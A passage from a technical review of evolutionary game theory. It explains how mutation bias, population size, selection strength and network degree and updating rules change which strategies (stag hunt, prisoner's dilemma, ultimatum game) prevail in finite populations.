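With more strategies, a much weaker bias can matter. In the weak-selection formulas, a strategy that mutants adopt twice as often as another counts as two identical strategies. For the game with loners, this implies that cooperators lead defectors under rare mutation if more than 20% of mutants become loners and the rest divide equally between the other two types. If fewer than 20% become loners, defectors lead. The equal rates assumed above make one third of mutants loners, so cooperators lead. Lowering μ further cannot reveal that the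 result depends on the share of mutants that become loners.

Some mutations may also be impossible in a single step. García and Traulsen studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma with eight strategies, each described by three binary digits that specify what to do in the first round, after the partner cooperates, and after the partner defects. They compared uniform mutation, which can turn any strategy into any other, with mutation that changes one digit at a time. Tit-for-tat differs from unconditional defection in two digits, so one-digit mutation cannot produce it directly in a population of defectors. Under one-digit mutation, tit-for-tat was the most common strategy over a much smaller range of β, and unconditional defection overtook it at a much lower β.

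The binary description is plausible but still a modelling choice. When García and Traulsen swapped the positions of two strategies in the scheme, a strategy that defects once and then always cooperates became the most common under strong selection. Choosing between such schemes would require knowing which strategies people or organisms actually move between, which can't be learned from the payoff table.

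Reluctance to change strategy can affect outcomes as much as a preference for certain strategies. García and Traulsen suggest that loners may be risk-averse and therefore slow to join a public goods game. In the voluntary game with 100 individuals, punishers prevail 94% of the time under uniform mutation and loners just under 2%. If loners tried other strategies only 1/53 as often as everyone else, the population would spend half its time with nobody participating.

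### Mutation rates that depend on the state

Individuals may also experiment more in some situations than in others. *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) examines how this affects the result of Mailath and colleagues that ongoing mutation selects the risk-dominant strategy in coordination games. In their model, all-stag wins the stag hunt with N = 20 because leaving all-hare takes ten simultaneous mutations and leaving all-stag takes eleven. If every mutation has probability ε, the probability of leaving all-hare is of order ε¹⁰ and that of leaving all-stag is of order ε¹¹.

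Suppose individuals mutate with probability ε^α, with α > 1, whenever fewer than ten hunt stag. The probability of leaving all-hare is then of order ε^(10α). If α exceeds 1.1, this is smaller than ε¹¹, and the population spends nearly all its time hunting hare. At ε = 0.001 and α = 1.1, hare hunters mutate once in 2,000 decisions instead of once in 1,000.

Bergin and Lipman proved a much more general result. For any process without mutation and any long-run distribution that it allows, such as all-stag, all-hare or a given division of time between them, there are mutation rates that go to zero and whose stationary distribution comes arbitrarily close to that distribution. With two uniform states, lowering the mutation rate in one relative to the other makes the population spend more time there. The theorem extends this to any number of states and almost any way in which mutation might work.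 Which equilibrium is selected therefore depends on how mutation rates are assumed to differ between states, not on mutation alone.

The theorem depends on mutation rates that vanish at different speeds. If hare hunters always mutate half as often as stag hunters, stag hunting still wins in the limit, because a constant factor cannot offset an extra power of ε. This could be used to defend the original result, but only if mutation is rare enough. At ε = 0.001, halving the hare hunters' rate roughly cancels the advantage of stag hunting, just as α = 1.1 does.

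Bergin and Lipman give a reason why mutation rates might differ between states. In one of their examples, two players earn 8 each if both play strategy 1 and 6 each if both play strategy 2. If they play different strategies, strategy 1 earns 0 and strategy 2 earns 4. Strategy 2 is risk-dominant, since it earns more once over 40% of the population use it. But players have little reason to experiment when everyone plays strategy 1, because they all earn the highest payoff in the game, whereas they might experiment when everyone plays strategy 2 in the hope of earning more. In a large population, an α above 3/2 for the states that lead to strategy 1 is enough for strategy 1 to win.

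They conclude that modellers need an account of what mutations are and why they occur. Van Damme and Weibull (1998) supplied one in *Evolution with Mutations Driven by Control Costs*, treating mutations as mistakes that players can make less likely at some cost. They find that the risk-dominant equilibrium is again selected in two-strategy coordination games. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) argues that this result follows from the assumption that players take into account how much they would lose by a mistake, not from the cost of control.

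The payoffs support that diagnosis. In Bergin and Lipman's game, a player who deviates loses 4 when everyone else plays strategy 1 and 6 when everyone else plays strategy 2. Players who weigh these losses are more careful when everyone plays strategy 2, which makes that equilibrium even harder to leave. In any symmetric two-strategy coordination game, a player who deviates loses more at the risk-dominant equilibrium, so this account of mistakes always favours that equilibrium.

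The disagreement is therefore about why people deviate. If they experiment because they are dissatisfied with their payoffs, mutation is rarer where payoffs are high, but if they deviate by mistake, it is rarer where mistakes lose them more. In the stag hunt, both explanations favour all-stag, where everyone earns 10 rather than the 3 they earn in all-hare, and deviating reduces a player's payoff by 4 rather than 3. In Bergin and Lipman's game, the two explanations favour different outcomes, so the prediction depends on which is right.

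### The ultimatum game

The choice of mutants has also affected an explanation of human fairness. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, and both get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, but people often reject low ones. In *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*, Rand, Tarnita and colleagues (2013) let strategies evolve, each consisting of an offer and a demand, which is the smallest offer the player will accept. Over a range of parameters, average offers were between 30% and 50% and average demands between 25% and 40%, which resembles behaviour in experiments.

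Their explanation is that rejecting a low offer hurts the proposer more than the responder. Suppose one player offers and demands 40%, another offers and demands 10%, and each proposes once. The fairer player earns 0.6 and the other 0.4. If the fairer player accepted the offer of 10%, it would earn 0.7 but the other would earn 1.3. Rejection therefore improves the fairer player's relative position, which can help its strategy spread in a finite population when selection is weak.

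Akdeniz and van Veelen (2023), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, object that biased mutation drives the result. If mutants draw their demands evenly from 0 to 100%, they demand 50% on average. In a population where everyone demands 10%, nine out of ten mutants demand more, so mutation pushes demands up even if selection pushes them down. An average demand of 30% may therefore reflect a balance between mutation and selection, without selection favouring fairness.

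Varying μ cannot settle whether the result depends on selection alone, because mutation still pushes demands upward at lower rates, only more weakly. Even in the rare-mutation limit, most mutants entering a population with low demands demand more than the residents. A more informative test would keep μ and β fixed and change the range from which mutants draw their demands. If they drew uniformly between 0 and 20%, the average demand without selection would be 10%. If the result depended on selection alone, demands would still rise above 10%.

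## Population size

Population size N affects the outcome in three ways, and a simulation that varies N shows all three at once. N shifts the balance between selection and chance, and it can change which strategy is most common. With selection strength β = 0.1 and rare mutation, for example, hare hunting is more common than stag hunting in a population of ten, but less common in a population of twenty. In coordination games, a larger N also lengthens the time before a population leaves its initial state.

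### Selection against chance

In a finite population, the strategies' shares also change by luck, which biologists call random drift. The simplest illustration is a mutant whose fitness is always 1 + s while everyone else's is 1. In the Moran process, as Sample and Allen recall, its chance of taking over is

(1 − 1/(1 + s))/(1 − 1/(1 + s)^N).

For an advantage of 1%, this gives:

| N | Chance of takeover | Chance without the advantage | Ratio |
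|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5% | 10% | 1.05 |
| 100 | 1.6% | 1% | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.99% | 0.01% | 99 |

The individual advantage is the same in each row, but in the smallest population it makes almost no difference.

In the stag hunt, the ratio of the two fixation probabilities is the product of exp(βΔ(j)) over all mixed states j. At small β each factor is close to 1, but a larger population has more mixed states and so more factors. At β = 0.1, the long-run share of stag hunters is 45% for N = 10, 57% for N = 20, 86% for N = 50 and 99% for N = 100.

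The waiting times grow for a similar reason. In a larger population, a lone stag hunter's strategy has to pass through more states in which it earns less. Altrock and Traulsen (2008) calculate in *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* that even without selection, a successful mutant needs 2N(N − 1) steps on average to take over the population.

### Why the lead changes at fourteen hunters

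The leading strategy changes because individuals do not play against themselves. The payoff advantage of stag hunting is linear in j, so its average over all mixed states equals its value at an even split, and it is enough to compare payoffs there.

1. Suppose first that hunters do play against themselves. In an even split, everyone then meets N/2 stag hunters and N/2 hare hunters. A stag hunter earns 10 × N/2 = 5N in total and a hare hunter earns (6 + 3) × N/2 = 4.5N, so stag hunters are ahead by N/2.
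2. Now remove each hunter's encounter with itself. This costs a stag hunter 10 and a hare hunter only 3.
3. The stag hunters' lead falls by 7, to N/2 − 7, which is zero at N = 14.

| N | Total payoff of a stag hunter | Total payoff of a hare hunter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 42 |
| 14 | 60 | 60 |
| 20 | 90 | 87 |

*Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2004) describes this small-population effect as spite. In a population of two, a hunter who switches from stag to hare loses 4 but reduces the other's payoff by 10. Hare hunting spreads because copying depends on who earns more. With three hunters, a lone hare hunter still earns 6 against the stag hunters' 5. With four or more, the stag hunters have enough stag-hunting partners to earn more than a lone hare hunter.

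The correction of 7 does not shrink as the population grows; it only becomes small relative to N/2. Taylor and colleagues give an example in which nothing outweighs it: everyone earns 3 from meeting an A player and 1 from meeting a B player, whatever they play themselves. The two strategies are equally fit under the replicator equation, but in a finite population an A player has one fewer A partner than a B player, so B earns slightly more. If fitness equals payoff, B's fixation probability is three times A's at every N, and A's long-run share under rare mutation is 25% even among a million individuals. DeVille and Galiardi (2015), in *Finite-size effects and switching times for Moran dynamics with mutation*, likewise found parameters that make no difference in the infinite limit but still bias large finite populations.

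The general condition for A to lead, proved by Antal and colleagues, rearranges to N(a + b − c − d) > 2(a − d). The difference between the two sides is linear in N, so the lead changes at most once as the population grows. The condition reduces to b > c at N = 2 and approaches a + b > c + d in large populations. If the same strategy leads in both cases, it leads at every population size, and a simulation does not need to vary N.

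In the Moran process with fitness equal to payoff, population size can change which strategy selection favours. In one game that Taylor and colleagues examine, A earns 3.1 against A and 1.02 against B, while B earns 3 against A and 1 against B, so A is the better choice against either opponent. Yet in populations of up to 30, a single B is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant, whose chance is 1/N, and a single A is less likely to. In populations of 31 to 50, both chances are below 1/N. Selection favours A only in populations of 51 or more.

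### The one-third rule

The comparison with 1/N is a different test from the comparison between the two strategies. Nowak and colleagues say that selection favours A replacing B if the fixation probability of a single A exceeds 1/N, the value without selection. Under weak selection, they show that this is the case if

a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) > c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4).

This inequality holds exactly when A players earn more than B players in a population with (N + 1)/3 A players. In the formula ρ_A = 1/(1 + γ(1) + γ(1)γ(2) + …), γ(j) is below 1 if A players earn more than B players when there are j of them. The factor γ(1) appears in all N − 1 products, γ(2) in N − 2 of them, and γ(N − 1) only in the last, so under weak selection the payoff advantage with j A players has weight N − j. The average of j under these weights is (N + 1)/3. Because the payoff advantage is linear in j, its weighted average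 equals its value at j = (N + 1)/3.

In a large population, (N + 1)/3 is close to a third of the population, so the unstable equilibrium has to lie below one third. Traulsen and Hauert explain this intuitively by noting that a successful invader meets its own type in a third of its encounters on average over the whole invasion. The rule covers a wide range of models. Wu and colleagues report that Lessard and Ladret proved it for every process in the domain of Kingman's coalescent, a standard model of ancestry in population genetics.

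The tests for invasion, takeover and long-run lead thus compare the same two payoffs in different mixtures:

| Question | A must earn more than B when the number of A players is | For N = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Does a single A earn more than the B players? | 1 | 1 |
| Is A's chance of takeover above 1/N under weak selection? | (N + 1)/3 | 7 |
| Is A more common in the long run? | N/2 | 10 |

In the stag hunt with N = 20, stag hunters earn more than hare hunters once there are at least ten stag hunters. They pass the last test but fail the other two. Selection therefore opposes takeover by a single stag hunter, but it opposes takeover by a single hare hunter more strongly. At β = 0.1, for example, a stag hunter has a 1.8% chance of taking over and a hare hunter has a 1.3% chance, compared with 5% for either without selection. Stag hunting is therefore still more common in the long run.

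Traulsen and Hauert list this as one of the standard cases for large populations. It occurs whenever the unstable equilibrium lies between one third and one half. At N = 20, the payoff for hunting stag together would have to be above 13, instead of 10, for weak selection to favour a single stag hunter taking over the population. A paper reporting that selection "favours" a strategy should therefore specify which test it used.

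The rule also assumes a constant N. Simulations of growing populations in *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants* (2016) show that a mutant's chance of takeover can rise with β even when the unstable equilibrium is at one third or above.

### Evolutionary stability in a finite population

The classical definition of evolutionary stability considers only whether rare mutants earn less than the residents. In a finite population, such mutants can still take over by chance, and once they are common they may have the advantage. Nowak and colleagues therefore call a strategy B evolutionarily stable in a population of size N if it meets two conditions against every other strategy A:

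- A single A earns less than the B players, which means b(N − 1) < c + d(N − 2).
- A single A takes over with probability below 1/N.

Hare hunting meets both conditions at every N. Stag hunting meets the first from N = 4 and, under weak selection, the second from N = 6. Populations of six or more therefore have two stable strategies, as in the classical theory. However, stag hunting is favored over hare hunting only when N exceeds 14.

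In other games, the set of stable strategies changes more drastically with population size. Nowak and colleagues give an example with two strategies, A and B, that are both stable by the classical definition. Only B is stable in populations of up to 12, both are stable in populations of 13 to 52, and only A is stable in populations of 53 or more. In a second example, B always earns more than A in an infinite population, yet A is the only stable strategy in populations of up to 17. Classical stability is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for stability in a small finite population. In large populations it is necessary but, under weak selection, not sufficient.

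The new definition changed what the theory implies about cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma between tit-for-tat and unconditional defection, let the payoffs per round be 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Defection is stable by the classical definition however long the game lasts. But under weak selection, a single tit-for-tat player is more likely than a neutral mutant to take over a population of three if the game lasts more than 10.5 rounds on average. The threshold falls to 6.75 rounds for a population of four and to three rounds for a large population. Nowak and colleagues found that intermediate population sizes are best for starting cooperation. In very small populations, helping a competitor is too great a disadvantage, and in very large ones, selection against rare cooperators is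 too strong.

### The order of the limits

"Large populations under weak selection" can refer to two different limits. One can first make β very small at a given N and then let N grow, which keeps βN small. Or one can let N grow at a given β and only then make β small, in which case βN is large throughout. Sample and Allen define both limits formally for the Moran process and derive the conditions for A to succeed. Apart from ties, they are:

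| | Weak selection first | Large population first |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of takeover is above 1/N | a + 2b > c + 2d | b > d and a + b ≥ c + d |
| A's chance of takeover is above B's | a + b > c + d | a + b > c + d |

The condition in the top left is the one-third rule, which has no known counterpart for the other order of limits. Suppose two hare hunters who meet earn 1 instead of 3, so the payoffs are 10, 0, 6 and 1. If the weak-selection limit comes first, a single stag hunter is more likely than a neutral mutant to take over the population, because 10 > 8. If the large-population limit comes first, it is not, because b = 0 is less than d = 1. Stag hunting is favored over hare hunting in both orders, because 10 > 7.

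The disagreement comes from the unfavourable states that stag hunting must pass through before it has the advantage. In this game they make up about a fifth of the mixed states. If βN is tiny, selection barely matters in these states, and the advantage in the other four fifths outweighs the disadvantage. If N grows at a fixed β, the number of unfavourable states grows too, and the chance of getting past them falls exponentially. The next table gives a single stag hunter's chance of takeover under pairwise comparison as a multiple of 1/N.

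| N | β = 0.001 | βN = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.03 | 1.23 |
| 1,000 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 10,000 | 1.12 | 1.27 |
| 100,000 | 0.0004 | 1.27 |

At β = 0.001, selection favours the takeover in populations of 12 to just under 12,000 and opposes it in smaller and larger ones. Taylor and colleagues found the same pattern with much stronger selection. In their coordination game with payoffs 2.9, 1.8, 2.2 and 2, where fitness equals payoff, selection favours A replacing B only in populations of 10 to 76.

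Sample and Allen point out that the limits of weak selection and large population size can be combined in infinitely many ways. Traulsen, Pacheco and Imhof (2006), in *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability*, show that the applicable concept of stability depends on the product of population size N and selection strength. If this product is far below 1, the one-third rule and the finite-population definition hold. If it is far above 1, the classical definition is sufficient. In between, the critical position of the unstable equilibrium depends on the individual payoffs, so no single fraction can serve as the threshold in place of one third. The same holds for a pairwise comparison process and for the Wright–Fisher process, in which a new generation replaces the whole population at once.

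A statement about the large-population limit is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what happens to β. *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics* (2025) describes the relation between time step length, population size and fitness as critical to defining the limit.

### When resistance to invasion is not enough

Nowak and colleagues show that, for a given payoff table and selection strength, the chance that a mutant that earns less when rare takes over approaches zero as N grows. In a large enough population, it is therefore enough to check whether rare mutants earn less, but how large depends on the game. Suppose A players earn an enormous payoff from each other and B players earn nothing from A players. A single A then needs to produce only one copy of itself before it is practically certain to take over. Under weak selection, its chance of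 producing that copy is about one half, however large the population.

Such payoffs are extreme, but Molina and Earn (2021), in *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models*, prove that ordinary, smooth payoffs can have a similar effect. In their version of the snowdrift game, group members contribute any amount they like to a common good. Each member's payoff is a benefit that depends on the total contribution, minus a cost that depends on their own. For any population size, Molina and Earn construct a game and a resident contribution such that every sufficiently similar mutant earns less than the residents when rare, yet is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant would be.

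In one example, 200 individuals play in groups of five. The benefit to each member is the square of the total contribution, the cost of contributing x is about 2x + 1.009x², and the residents contribute 0.257. According to the formulas Molina and Earn derive, a lone mutant with a slightly different contribution earns less than the residents, but two or more mutants earn more. Selection therefore opposes the mutants in only one of the 199 possible mixes of mutants and residents. Simulations with ten million runs per mutant strategy confirmed that selection favours the mutants taking over.

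This is compatible with the theorem for a fixed payoff table, because the mutants here can be arbitrarily similar to the residents. The payoff difference shrinks with the square of the difference in contributions, so for any N there are mutants on which selection is weak. Choosing the mutant after the population size is equivalent to taking the weak-selection limit before the large-population limit.

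Molina and Earn also fix the game and let the population grow. The outcome then depends on whether mutants with slightly different contributions earn more or less than the last remaining resident. If they earn less in all large populations, the resident strategy resists both invasion and takeover once the population is large enough, under any rule for turning payoffs into reproduction. If they earn more, as in the example, some rules favour their takeover and others oppose it, however large the population is. An infinite-population model can't determine the outcome in this case because it doesn't specify the rule.

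### Varying N with β or βN held fixed

Researchers who vary N must also choose how to set β. The table gives the long-run share of stag hunters under rare mutation, with the original payoffs, for two ways of setting β that agree at N = 20.

| N | β = 0.1 | βN = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 40% |
| 20 | 57% | 57% |
| 50 | 86% | 67% |
| 100 | 99% | 70% |
| 10,000 | Practically 100% | 73% |

Varying population size with β fixed shows what happens when more individuals follow the same copying rule, which is usually what matters for predictions about larger groups. However, the result combines the growing weight of selection with the effect of individuals not playing against themselves. Selection gains weight even faster when payoffs are summed instead of averaged.

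With βN fixed, the balance between selection and chance stays roughly constant. The remaining effect of N comes mainly from the correction for self-play, which reverses the ranking at N = 14 in both columns and fades in larger populations. Varying N this way helps check whether a large-population formula already applies at a given N. It is a poor test of whether the outcome would be the same in a larger group, because keeping βN fixed means that individuals respond less to payoffs as the group grows.

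Suppose a study finds a share of 70% at N = 100 with β = 0.02. If it increases N to 10,000 and keeps βN at 2, the share rises only to 73%, and the outcome looks robust to population size. If it keeps β at 0.02 instead, the share is already above 99.99% at N = 1,000.

The mutation rate requires a similar decision, because its effect depends mainly on Nμ. With three or more strategies, raising N at a fixed μ can change their ranking just by making mutations more frequent in the population as a whole.

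## Mean degree of the network

Having fewer neighbours can help cooperation, but only under some updating rules. When the neighbours of a vacant position compete to fill it, selection favours cooperators if the benefit of helping is large enough relative to the number of neighbours. Under the pairwise comparison rule, where individuals compare their payoff with a neighbour's, weak selection opposes cooperation at every mean degree. Outcomes can also differ between networks with the same mean degree. Cooperation can succeed on a large ring but not on a large star, although individuals in both have about two neighbours on average.

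### The benefit-cost rule

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, studied a prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator pays a cost for each neighbour, who receives a benefit. Defectors pay nothing and give nothing. Under death-birth updating, a random individual dies at each step, and its neighbours compete for the vacancy in proportion to their fitness. On a large network where everyone has k neighbours, weak selection raises a single cooperator's chance of takeover above 1/N if

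benefit/cost > k.

The derivation compares a cooperator and a defector who compete for the same vacancy. Each has k − 1 other neighbours. Let q_C be the share of cooperators among the cooperator's other neighbours, and q_D the share among the defector's.

1. When a cooperator's offspring replaces a defector, the network gains 1 + (k − 1)q_D links between cooperators on average. One link is to the parent, and the rest are to other cooperators around the vacancy.
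2. When a defector's offspring replaces a cooperator, (k − 1)q_C such links disappear.
3. Under weak selection the two events are about equally frequent, and the local arrangement settles long before the overall share of cooperators changes much. Gains and losses then balance, so (k − 1)q_C = (k − 1)q_D + 1.
4. The cooperator therefore has one more cooperating neighbour than the defector. It earns one extra benefit and pays k costs, so its payoff advantage is benefit − k × cost.

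With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, the advantage of cooperation is 1 at k = 4 and −7 at k = 12, so selection favours cooperation only on the sparser network. Lim and Masuda compared these two degrees in their trust game.

The first two steps use pair approximation, which assumes that an individual's strategy depends statistically only on its immediate neighbour's. Ohtsuki and colleagues checked the rule, benefit/cost > k, with a million simulation runs per setting on rings, lattices and three kinds of random network, with k from 2 to 10. The results suggested that the condition is necessary but not quite sufficient. The rule fitted the simulations better with 500 individuals than with 100, and worse at k = 10 on networks where individuals had unequal numbers of neighbours.

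*Strategy selection in structured populations* (Tarnita, Ohtsuki et al., 2009) cites a more exact threshold for a finite population, (N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

| N | Benefit/cost needed at k = 4 | Benefit/cost needed at k = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | No ratio is enough |
| 100 | 4.3 | 15.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.02 | 12.3 |

At k = 4, a ratio of 5 is therefore enough only in populations above 32. If everyone is linked to at least half the population, no ratio is enough.

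### Other updating rules

Under birth-death updating, an individual reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. The relevant competition is now between a cooperator and a defector who are neighbours. The cooperator still has one more cooperator among its k − 1 other neighbours than the defector has, but the defector also has the cooperator as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same benefits, but only the cooperator bears a cost. At k = 4 and a cost of 1 per neighbour, the cooperator earns 4 less than the defector, however large the benefit is.

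The same argument applies to pairwise comparison, where a focal individual compares itself with a neighbour. An individual's strategy can change only through a link between a cooperator and a defector, and on average the defector at such a link earns more. A lower k reduces the cooperator's disadvantage but never removes it. Under death-birth updating, the competitors are usually two steps apart, so the defector doesn't benefit from the cooperator it competes with.

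Ohtsuki and colleagues also consider imitation updating, in which a random individual either keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour's, with probabilities proportional to fitness. Its own payoff now counts too, which helps defectors at the edge of a cluster keep their strategy. The condition becomes benefit/cost > k + 2. For a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, the rules compare as follows:

| Updating rule | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 12 |
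|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | Cooperation favoured | Cooperation favoured | Opposed |
| Imitation | Cooperation favoured | Opposed | Opposed |
| Birth-death or pairwise comparison | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |

Someone who varied k under pairwise comparison with weak selection would find that defection is robust to mean degree. That finding wouldn't carry over to death-birth updating. (Stronger selection can change the result again, as the discussion of selection strength showed.)

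### The structure coefficient

Tarnita and colleagues extend the rule to any game between two strategies. Under weak selection, A is more common than B in the long run if

σa + b > c + σd,

where a, b, c and d are the payoffs and σ, the structure coefficient, depends on the network, the updating rule, N and μ but not on the payoffs. A σ above 1 gives extra weight to encounters between users of the same strategy.

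To first order, the effect of weak selection on A's average share is a weighted sum of the four payoffs. Swapping the names of the strategies exchanges a with d and b with c, and must reverse the sign of this effect. The weights on a and d are therefore equal and opposite, as are those on b and c, which leaves one ratio, σ. The argument requires that the updating rule treats both strategies alike and responds smoothly to small payoff differences. The direction of the inequality follows from a further condition, that A is not at a disadvantage when the only nonzero payoff is what A earns from B.

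In an unstructured population, σ is (N − 2)/N. Putting the stag hunt's payoffs into the inequality gives 10σ > 6 + 3σ, or σ > 6/7, which is the familiar condition N > 14. On a large network with death-birth updating and rare mutation, σ is (k + 1)/(k − 1), which is always above 1, so stag hunting is the more common strategy at every k.

The leader does change with k if hare hunting is more tempting. For example, if a hare hunter whose partner tries for stag earns 9 instead of 6, each strategy is still a best reply to itself, but hare hunting becomes risk-dominant.

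| k | σ | Stag: 10σ | Hare: 9 + 3σ | More common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.67 | 16.7 | 14.0 | Stag |
| 8 | 1.29 | 12.9 | 12.9 | Tie |
| 12 | 1.18 | 11.8 | 12.5 | Hare |

With few neighbours, stag hunters meet each other often enough for the gains to outweigh the risk. Under birth-death updating, however, σ is 1 on any large regular network, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, so hare hunting leads at every k. Pairwise comparison gives the same ranking. The network correction to the payoffs, described under selection strength, multiplies a + b − c − d by k/(k − 2), which can enlarge the difference but not change its sign.

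Mean degree can also affect the result of one test and not another. In the original stag hunt, the ranking is the same at every mean degree k. But according to the formulas of Ohtsuki and colleagues, a single stag hunter's chance of taking over exceeds 1/N only up to k = 11 under death-birth updating and k = 3 under birth-death updating.

The mutation rate also affects σ. In a ring of five individuals with death-birth updating, σ is 1.4 when mutation is rare, but simulations by Tarnita and colleagues gave 1.27 at a mutation rate of 0.2. In the game with the more tempting hare, stag hunting leads only if σ is above 1.29, so a mutation rate of 0.2 would put hare hunting ahead without any change in k.

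All these values assume that individuals compete with, or copy, the same neighbours they play with. If they play with h neighbours and copy from g, and l individuals belong to both groups, the death-birth threshold becomes gh/l. With four neighbours of each kind, the threshold is 4 if the groups coincide and 8 if they share two members. If they share none, no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation, so mean degree alone doesn't determine the threshold.

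### Networks with the same mean degree

Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2017), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, found the exact weak-selection condition for any network under death-birth updating. They trace strategies back in time. Each individual got its strategy from a neighbour, who got it from a neighbour in turn, so the ancestral lines of two individuals wander across the network at random until they meet. The sooner they can be expected to meet, the more likely the two individuals are to share a strategy. Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the average meeting times for individuals at the two ends of a random walk of one, two and three steps. Selection favours cooperation if

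benefit × (t₃ − t₁) > cost × t₂.

A cooperator competes for vacancies with individuals two steps away. Its own neighbours are one step away, and its competitors' neighbours are three steps away. The left-hand side measures how much more help the cooperator receives than its competitors do, and the right-hand side measures how much more it loses by helping. On a regular network, t₂ is N − 2 and t₃ − t₁ is N/k − 2, which gives the finite-population threshold above.

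On a star, where one central individual is linked to everyone else, a three-step walk ends among the same individuals as a one-step walk, so t₃ equals t₁ and cooperation can't succeed however large the benefit. The table gives thresholds for very large populations in which individuals average their payoffs over their neighbours.

| Network | Mean degree | Benefit/cost needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 2 |
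| Star | 2 | No ratio is enough |
| Two stars joined at their centres | 2 | 2.5 |
| Two stars joined at outer members | 2 | 3 |
| Many stars with all centres linked | 2 | 1.5 |
| Star with outer members linked in pairs | 3 | 8 |
| Star with outer members linked in a ring | 4 | 7.7 |

These examples also show that adding links can help cooperation. Linking the outer members of a star in pairs makes cooperation possible, and linking them in a ring lowers the threshold for cooperation slightly further. Cooperation fails again if everyone is linked to everyone, so an intermediate mean degree is best in this sequence of networks.

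In 2006, Tang and colleagues found in simulations of the prisoner's dilemma that cooperation peaked at an intermediate mean degree. *Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on heterogeneous Newman-Watts small-world network* describes the rise towards such a peak. On a ring-like network with added shortcuts, cooperation became more common as the number of shortcuts rose from 800 to 1,000 and then 1,200. The paper also states that cooperation declines once there are so many shortcuts that nearly all players are connected to one another.

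Allen and colleagues calculated the threshold for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 individuals, generated in ten different ways. In 71% of them, a large enough benefit made selection favour cooperation. Cooperation generally became harder as mean degree rose, but thresholds varied considerably among networks with the same mean. Even the number of neighbours each individual has doesn't determine the threshold, because some networks of six individuals match in these numbers but have different thresholds.

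Counting neighbours is also misleading if some links matter more than others. Suppose everyone has 12 neighbours, including one close partner whom they are ten times as likely to interact with and copy as any of the others. In a large population the threshold is then (10 + 11)²/(10² + 11), or about 4, instead of 12, so cooperation with a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1 would succeed. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, therefore replace k with an "effective degree" for networks in which everyone's links have the same total weight.

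Whether a network is predicted to promote cooperation can therefore depend on how researchers record its links. In networks of Grevy's zebras and Asiatic wild asses, Allen and colleagues found that counting every observed association produced dense networks that behaved like unstructured populations, while giving most of the weight to preferred companions produced networks that can promote cooperation.

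### Hubs and the way payoffs add up

Santos and Pacheco found in 2005 that networks with a few highly connected hubs greatly help cooperators survive under strong selection, and such networks then became prominent in this field. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* presents this finding and the benefit-cost rule as evidence that sparse networks make cooperators competitive.

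The effect depends on adding up payoffs from all neighbours. With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1 again, a cooperating hub with 20 neighbours, ten of whom cooperate, earns 10 × 5 − 20 × 1 = 30. A defector with two neighbours, the hub and another defector, earns 5 and is likely to copy the hub. As more neighbours do so, the hub's payoff rises towards 80. A defecting hub would start with 50, but its payoff would fall towards zero as its neighbours copied it.

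If individuals average their payoffs instead, the cooperating hub earns 1.5 and the defector 2.5, so the defector has no reason to copy the hub. *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (2014) reports that averaging removes most of the advantage of scale-free networks. It also finds that when cooperators were initially rare, cooperation declined with mean degree if payoffs were summed but increased if they were averaged, so the two conventions differed less on denser networks. With averaging, individuals with few neighbours also became more important for the spread of cooperation.

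On heterogeneous networks, even the direction of mean degree's effect is ambiguous unless a study specifies whether it sums or averages payoffs over neighbours. On regular networks, this choice does not matter under weak selection. *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* (2019) explains that summing in that case only multiplies both benefit and cost by the number of neighbours, which leaves the benefit-to-cost threshold unchanged.

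### Clustering

Pair approximation ignores clustering, the tendency of an individual's neighbours to be neighbours of each other. The benefit-cost rule still holds on clustered regular networks, because the exact threshold under weak selection and death-birth updating depends only on population size N and degree k. A lattice with eight neighbours per individual therefore has the same threshold as an unclustered random regular network of the same size and degree.

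This protection covers little beyond the ranking of two strategies in a two-player game. The chance that a single stag hunter takes over also depends on how strategies are arranged in groups of three, so clustering can shift the limits of k = 11 and k = 3. For games with more than two players, *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs* (Peña, Wu and colleagues, 2016) found that simulations matched its approximations on rings and random regular networks but differed systematically on other networks.

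At high mean degree, the details of the network may stop affecting outcomes. *The evolution of cooperation in a mobile population on random networks* (2023) compares several kinds of network on which individuals move. Above a certain mean degree, each kind produced the same qualitative outcomes as a fully connected network of 50 positions. This threshold was much lower than the fully connected network's degree of 49, but it differed between kinds of network, so modellers can't use a single cut-off to decide when to ignore structure.

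### Critical degrees

Dubey and Chakraborty apply their two stability conditions, one on payoffs and one on the chance of takeover, to populations of 11 to 200 under birth-death updating. Each population has ten mutants, divided 1 to 9 or 9 to 1. A critical degree is a value of k at which one of these conditions starts or stops holding.

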